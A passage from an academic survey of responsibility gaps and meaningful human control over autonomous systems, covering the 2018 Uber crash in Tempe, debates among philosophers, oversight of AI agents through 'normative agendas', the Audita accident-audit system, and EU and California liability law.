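According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Instead, it switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to keep the car from reacting to false alarms. An alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also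 disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator had been looking at her phone and did not brake until after the impact.

The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

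In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci get two details wrong in their brief account of the crash. They blame a technical failure in the sensing system, but the sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash. The failure lay in the software that interpreted the data and in Uber's decisions about when the car should brake. They also write that the legal process considered the operator negligent and liable for the death. When they published, she was still awaiting trial, and the news report they cite says only that prosecutors had charged her. The first correction strengthens their argument because it draws more attention to Uber's choices.

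The operator had operational control, because the car would have responded if she had braked, but it did not respond to her more distal reason to avoid killing anyone. She knew she was supposed to watch the road, and nobody forced her to look at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had left her alone to supervise a system that rarely needed her, which is a task people do badly. The 2021 version of tracing counts this in her favour, because it considers whether she was realistically capable of doing her job.

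Uber planned to develop its technology by testing it on public roads, and the car's behaviour served that plan. Uber's engineers knew about the delay before braking and relied on the operator to make up for it. This resembles the example of the programmers and commanders, in which those who know a system's limits expect someone else to answer for it. It is harder to say whether any one person at Uber satisfied the tracing condition, because that depends on what individual managers knew.

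Arizona's authorities allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies, which is a still more distal reason. The authorities may not have understood the car well enough to satisfy the tracing condition, but they could be at fault for not finding out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute some "prima facie" culpability to both Uber and the authorities, and think both owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation.

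This probably does not close a culpability gap. If Uber's managers were to blame, they were already to blame on the night of the crash, so there was no gap. The courts had merely failed to hold them responsible. If the managers had a legitimate excuse, analysing their reasons afterwards would not remove it. The safety board also identified Uber and Arizona without any theory of meaningful human control.

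The theory is more useful before a crash, when a company can still change what people know and are able to do. If Uber had given a named manager the job of checking how operators behaved, along with the information and authority to act on it, that manager would have had less excuse for an operator's inattention and might also have prevented the death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to ensure that someone can and will prevent harm, not just to provide someone to blame.

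### Whose reasons should the system track?

The argument about Uber and Arizona uses tracking to identify who was responsible, but the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that tracking may be unable to do this. He first distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one.

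Mecacci and Santoni de Sio described tracking mostly in terms of intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake. People with a severe addiction act on their desires all the time, but on Fischer and Ravizza's account they lack control because they cannot respond to good reasons to stop. A theory based on that account should therefore require systems to track normative reasons.

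But this leads to a problem, which he sets out roughly as follows:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking is supposed to play an important part in this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone, tracking cannot play that part.
4. Therefore, meaningful human control is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

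Classical utilitarians hold this view because they think everyone has the same reason to promote happiness. Many other philosophers accept that at least some reasons are agent-neutral. In Tempe, the most important reason was that braking would save Herzberg's life. Uber's engineers and Arizona's officials had that reason as much as the operator did, so responding to it would not have made the car track any one of them in particular.

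Veluwenkamp describes three possible solutions. Defenders of the theory could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would put them at odds with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's account. The third option, which he prefers, is to let tracing alone determine who is responsible, while tracking only requires the system to respond to the right reasons. This seems sensible, but tracking would then no longer extend culpability to companies and regulators, which is one of the benefits Santoni de Sio and Mecacci claim for it. To establish culpability in the Tempe case, people would have to show what individuals at Uber and in Arizona's government understood about the car and their own roles.

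### Setting limits and goals in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a different reply while extending the theory to AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Requiring a person to approve every step leaves little point in having an agent, but a person who reviews only the overall results may discover a harmful pattern too late.

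Their example is an agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It declines meetings when she is busy, and each refusal looks reasonable. But after a week, most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision, because their requests tend to come at short notice. She would object to this pattern, which no single refusal would have revealed.

Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. The agenda would set out the agent's goals, what it may and may not do, the values it should consider and when it must hand a decision back to her. She would regularly inspect what the agent had done and revise the agenda. In terms of the proximity scale, the agenda makes her distal reasons explicit enough for the agent to track.

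They reply to Veluwenkamp that these reasons come from her roles. She has a reason to make time for these students because she is their supervisor, and a reason to protect unpublished work because her institution has rules about confidentiality. Even if everyone has some reason to care about confidentiality, that reason enters the agenda through her position. A system that tracks the agenda therefore tracks her reasons in particular.

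The reply works for the research leader, and it could help with Tempe too, since it was the operator's job to watch the road and state officials' job to oversee testing. But the roles seem to account for most of the responsibility. Once people know that watching the road was the operator's job, they can say what she was responsible for without asking what the car tracked. Baum and colleagues also accept that their reply limits the theory to cases where someone has a suitable role. They leave aside systems with several people in charge and cases where an institution is in charge, which would exclude much of what happened in Tempe.

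They mention the four gaps only in a footnote, and their section on responsibility does not discuss them one by one. Some of it still corresponds to the 2021 division. The research leader exercises active responsibility by writing and revising the agenda. If harm occurs, she has to answer for it even if she was not at fault, and she is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. So there may still be harms for which nobody is culpable, but someone has to answer for them. Public accountability gets the least attention because the example involves a private individual, not a public agency.

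Baum and colleagues claim to close the responsibility gap "on its accountability dimension", meaning that someone will always owe an account of any harm within the scope of her role. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci described a slightly different gap, in which the doctor owes an explanation but cannot give it. Baum and colleagues say that a student who missed out on supervision is still entitled to an answer even if the research leader cannot reconstruct why the agent refused, which preserves the leader's duty to answer but does not help her fulfil it.

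Baum and colleagues' separate requirement that people be able to inspect an agent's actions and compare them with the agenda would help. They also require that the agenda preserve the reasons behind its rules, and that revisions reliably change what the agent does. They think current agents probably do not meet these requirements, and conclude that deployment of a high-risk agent should wait if effective oversight depends on them. Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons.

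## Objections, tests and uses since 2022

### Blaming the driver

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator, not Uber. An experiment at Delft University of Technology suggests that many people would assign responsibility in much the same way. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five short stories about Robyn, whose partially automated car has been driving itself without trouble for a long time. The car then encounters a situation it cannot handle and alerts Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes.

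In one story, Robyn watches the road with full attention. In the other four, Robyn is distracted for a short or a long time, either on purpose (looking for a podcast, reading the news) or by daydreaming (about dinner or a holiday). Participants rated Robyn's awareness of the situation and ability to take control, each from 0 to 100. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were for the accident.

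Participants rated the distracted drivers less aware than the attentive one, at about 34 against 81 in the fitted model, and those who thought the driver less aware also thought the driver less able to take control. But they did not hold a less able driver significantly less responsible. The study could still have missed a modest effect, since the 99% confidence interval is compatible with a driver rated 50 points less able being rated about 12 points less responsible. Participants held distracted drivers somewhat more responsible than the attentive one, with no significant difference between daydreaming and reading the news. In the model, the manufacturer's responsibility rating was about 56 points below the driver's, and the car's was about 65 points below the driver's.

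This may be reasonable for the driver who reads the news, since, like a drunk driver, she brought about her own inability to respond. The attentive driver's score is harder to defend, because by the model's estimates Robyn still received about 70 points out of 100 after supervising the car exactly as the manufacturer asks. Participants often explained that the driver had chosen to use such a car and should have known what the manual required. The few who mentioned the limits of human attention and reaction speed held the driver less responsible. Most participants had little or no experience of driving such a car.

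The ratings also measure more than blame. Beckers and colleagues asked only how "responsible" each party was, and kept the question deliberately broad to cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Some participants may have given Robyn a high score simply because taking over was Robyn's job.

Beckers and colleagues write that their results "reveal a culpability gap", citing the 2021 paper for the term. They mean that people hold the driver more responsible than her ability warrants, which is misplaced blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term for cases in which nobody is a fair target of blame. The two can occur together when people who find no fair target settle on a scapegoat. But if the manufacturer deserves the blame that the driver receives, the blame is misplaced but there is no gap. An opinion survey cannot show which is true of Robyn's crash, because it measures whom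 people blame, not who deserves it.

### Is there a culpability gap at all?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, says a gap exists when an autonomous system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. He imagines an engineer who sends out a vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, and would be even more so if she had known that the risk was high or had wanted to hurt someone. Autonomy therefore excuses neither carelessness nor malice. Königs challenges those who worry about such gaps to name conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one.

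One candidate is conduct for which nobody yet knows what due care requires. Königs's engineer is an easy case because she does nothing. An engineer who tests her vehicle for a year may still not know whether a year was enough, and she cannot look up the answer as a bridge builder can. This was the point of the 2021 reply to Simpson and Müller. Königs also sets aside the problem of many hands, although he expects some of his findings to apply to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's car crash example depends on that problem.

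Königs also argues that responsibility gaps would not matter much if they existed. The main fear is that companies would lose their incentive to prevent harm, but he thinks they would keep it because carelessness would still be blameworthy. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, as a calamity is, so nobody can accept that gaps exist and be indifferent to them. This is mostly a dispute about a word, and Königs had already said in a footnote that he would deny that there are gaps if the definition includes the problem. A more relevant objection is that incentives are only one of the things at stake. Victims may also want to know that someone understands what went wrong, and a company's incentive to be careful does not give them that.

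Königs's challenge applies only to the culpability gap. He says that responsibility gaps concern "accountability", by which he means that people can justly praise or blame someone. His argument therefore does not cover cases such as a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis.

Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that the culpability gap exists. Matthias seems to hold that blame requires full and direct control over what a machine does. Khomkhunsorn thinks partial or indirect control is enough, such as the control of people who design a system, give it its tasks and can stop it. On this view, if the system causes harm and none of these people intended it or was negligent or reckless, the harm is a tragic accident and blame is inappropriate. Otherwise, the person who intended the harm or was negligent or reckless is to blame.

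Khomkhunsorn's argument gives too little attention to ignorance, which can also excuse people. Khomkhunsorn sets the knowledge condition aside in a footnote, arguing that the risks of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons are foreseeable in general. That is plausible for those two, but less so for a system that treats people unfairly in a way its designers could not have detected. Khomkhunsorn also leaves open how to tell negligence from blameless harm and how to divide responsibility among many people, and most real disputes would be about these questions.

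Khomkhunsorn accepts the gaps in accountability and active responsibility and considers them more urgent, but attributes them to a different cause. People who work with reliable automation come to feel that the machine is in charge and stop regarding its results as their own. Khomkhunsorn calls this a "moral buffer", a term borrowed from the engineer Mary Cummings. An official might then be able to explain a decision but feel no need to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's doctor, by contrast, may feel fully responsible for her patient but have no explanation to give.

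The two need different remedies. Khomkhunsorn mainly recommends education in ethics, which could help the official but would not make the doctor's software clearer. There is little evidence for this remedy so far. In one study that Khomkhunsorn cites, five groups of computer science students had to use a structured method of ethical decision-making in a design project. They paid more attention to transparency and responsibility, but the method did not seem to give them lasting motivation.

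### An abundance of people who must answer

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leaves too many people responsible, and that the difficulty is how to deal with them all. This is almost the opposite of Matthias's conclusion. Kiener understands responsibility as answerability, meaning that others can reasonably ask a person to explain her reasons for what she did. He proposes that someone is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this "strict moral answerability" because she need not have been at fault.

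Kiener takes his example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver takes every reasonable care but, through bad luck, runs over a child. If the driver shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him, most people would find him callous. Kiener explains this with Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who cannot take her children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow. The driver had a reason to protect pedestrians, and now that he has failed, the next best thing is to face the parents, explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it.

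Kiener then replaces the driver with an automated system. Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. Kiener borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's image to explain that responsibility is not divided like a pie, so adding people does not leave less for each. Testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed are answerable in the same way, although those who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer.

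Other philosophers disagree about the lorry driver. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and nothing in the driver's judgement led to the death. One could also think the driver owes the parents sympathy rather than an account of his reasons. Kiener concedes that he has no conclusive argument and offers his view as the best explanation of such cases.

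Even if Kiener is right, the culpability gap remains, because a person can be answerable without being blameworthy. On moral accountability, his argument shows that many people may owe an explanation, but it helps less when they cannot give one. Kiener says that an answer may be as short as "I did my best, but I failed", with a few words about circumstances beyond one's control. That might be enough from the lorry driver, but it would tell a patient almost nothing about why a system classified him as ill. It would not satisfy a parliament either, so the argument does little to close the public accountability gap. On active responsibility, Kiener's condition assumes that people have duties to prevent harm and does not address what happens when they fail to recognise those duties.

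### Control gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) propose abandoning the idea of responsibility gaps and worrying about "control gaps" instead. They develop the case in *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024), first arguing that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but no human being can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So whenever blame is fitting, somebody can be blamed, which means the definition contradicts itself.

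The incoherence argument works against those who say both that someone must deserve blame and that nobody does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can avoid this contradiction. In their culpability gap everyone has a legitimate excuse, so they need not claim that blaming anyone would be fitting.

Another of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's arguments is harder to answer. They think an apparent gap usually turns out to be either a blameless accident or a case of indirect blame. Suppose a factory machine injures a worker. Its operators are excused because they followed their instructions, but the safety officers are to blame because they neglected to install a crucial safeguard. Similarly, a self-driving car has no operator, but its engineers may have been negligent. The argument fits Tempe well, since the investigators found much to criticise in Uber's management. It fits less well when a disaster results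 from many lapses, each too small to deserve much blame, as may have happened with the 1987 ferry.

A control gap exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should imitate if it is a machine that cannot grasp moral reasons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain the shortfall in terms of risk. A drunk driver exposes others to an unacceptable risk, whereas a careful driver dazzled by the sun does not, even if her crash is just as bad. Society may forgive people for inherently human flaws and still refuse to accept similar flaws in a machine. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps. Meaningful human control is one of four ways to do so, and the others are safety engineering, social control and, more speculatively, machines that are themselves moral agents.

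This duty is a form of active responsibility, so the proposal preserves much of what the 2021 paper says about preventing harm. But a control gap is a defect in the machine or organisation, whereas a gap in active responsibility lies in the people who have the duty. Engineers who take their duty seriously may still build a car that is too dangerous, and a careless firm may build a safe one by luck. The proposal also inherits from Simpson and Müller the question of who decides which risks are acceptable. It does not address either accountability gap, because Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat responsibility gaps as a matter of blame. For example, a perfectly safe diagnostic system could still leave a doctor unable to explain her decisions.

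Veluwenkamp (2025) no longer discards the older term completely. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* argues that the current concept is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A separate category for problems of knowledge is useful, because not knowing who is to blame differs from there being nobody to blame. It would also help with public accountability, since a forum that cannot find out who made a decision has nobody to question. But neither new term obviously covers the manager who does not see that privacy is her concern.

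### Building accountability into weapons and AI agents

In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), which predates the division into four gaps, Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum tried to design accountability mechanisms for autonomous weapons. They define accountability as the obligation to explain one's actions to a forum, which is close to what the later paper calls public accountability. Their framework combines control at the level of the technology, the people working with it, and the institutions that govern its use. They compared this framework with the Dutch military's control instruments and found two main gaps in how those instruments would apply to autonomous weapons.

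In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) say that their system targets two of the four gaps, culpability and public accountability. Audita is designed for investigating accidents involving teams of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs every message it sends and lists the earlier messages it is acting on. The system seals these messages in a record that the manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator can all check, and that nobody can alter without detection.

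After an accident, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached it. It then looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome, and reruns events without them to check. An agent's degree of responsibility, ρ, is 1 divided by the total number of messages in that set and any others that the test has to hold fixed. If two robots each gave a command that was enough to cause an injury, both commands would have to be removed to prevent it, so each robot gets ρ = 1/2. Under Audita, an agent is culpable only if it also breached a duty registered for it in advance.

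Du and Chen tested their system, Audita, on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and the true degrees of responsibility. Audita had an average error of 0.159 without access to the correct answers, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. In 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused, Audita assigned no blame. The language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt included "NONE" as a possible answer. Du and Chen based the structure of most of their simulated accidents on public records of real ones, but have not tried the system on physical robots.

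The culprits in these tests are mostly software, which is not culpable in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's sense. If Audita finds that a planning program breached its duty, people still have to work out whether its developer or the factory that installed it was at fault. Du and Chen describe the verdict as an input to human and legal judgement. A verdict could stop companies from using a confused record to avoid blame, which would mostly help with the epistemic problem that Veluwenkamp distinguishes. It would not remove a valid excuse. Under Audita's rules, an agent that follows all its duties and still makes a harmful mistake is not culpable, and it may be that nobody who developed or installed it is culpable either.

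Findings of culpability also depend heavily on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but not the facts of each incident, the finding changed in about 70% of cases. An auditor therefore needs the settled standards of care that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say AI lacks. The prospects for public accountability are better, because a regulator with a reliable record can ask much more precise questions, but someone still has to appear before the regulator and answer them.

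### Reading current law through the four gaps

None of the following laws mentions the four gaps, and their drafters were pursuing other aims, so the comparison is an interpretation.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules resemble the tracing condition, and they mostly serve active responsibility because they give particular people a duty and the means to carry it out. They could also make blame fairer when oversight fails. Article 86 matters more for accountability because it gives people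 a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them.

These rules largely do not cover two of the debate's favourite examples. The Act excludes AI exclusively for military purposes, and it leaves car safety mainly to separate vehicle legislation. The timetable has also been disputed. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules were to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

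The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, which was Matthias's original concern.

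Like a no-fault scheme, the directive can compensate victims without settling who deserves blame. Its disclosure rules may reveal part of an explanation, but only to someone with a claim. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so a person whose only harm is the loss of a welfare benefit because of a faulty program would have to seek a remedy under other law.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to addressing Matthias's argument. In civil cases over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, it bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A lift manufacturer could therefore no longer defend itself by saying that its lift made its own decision, but it could still argue, as Matthias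 did, that nobody could have foreseen what the lift would learn.
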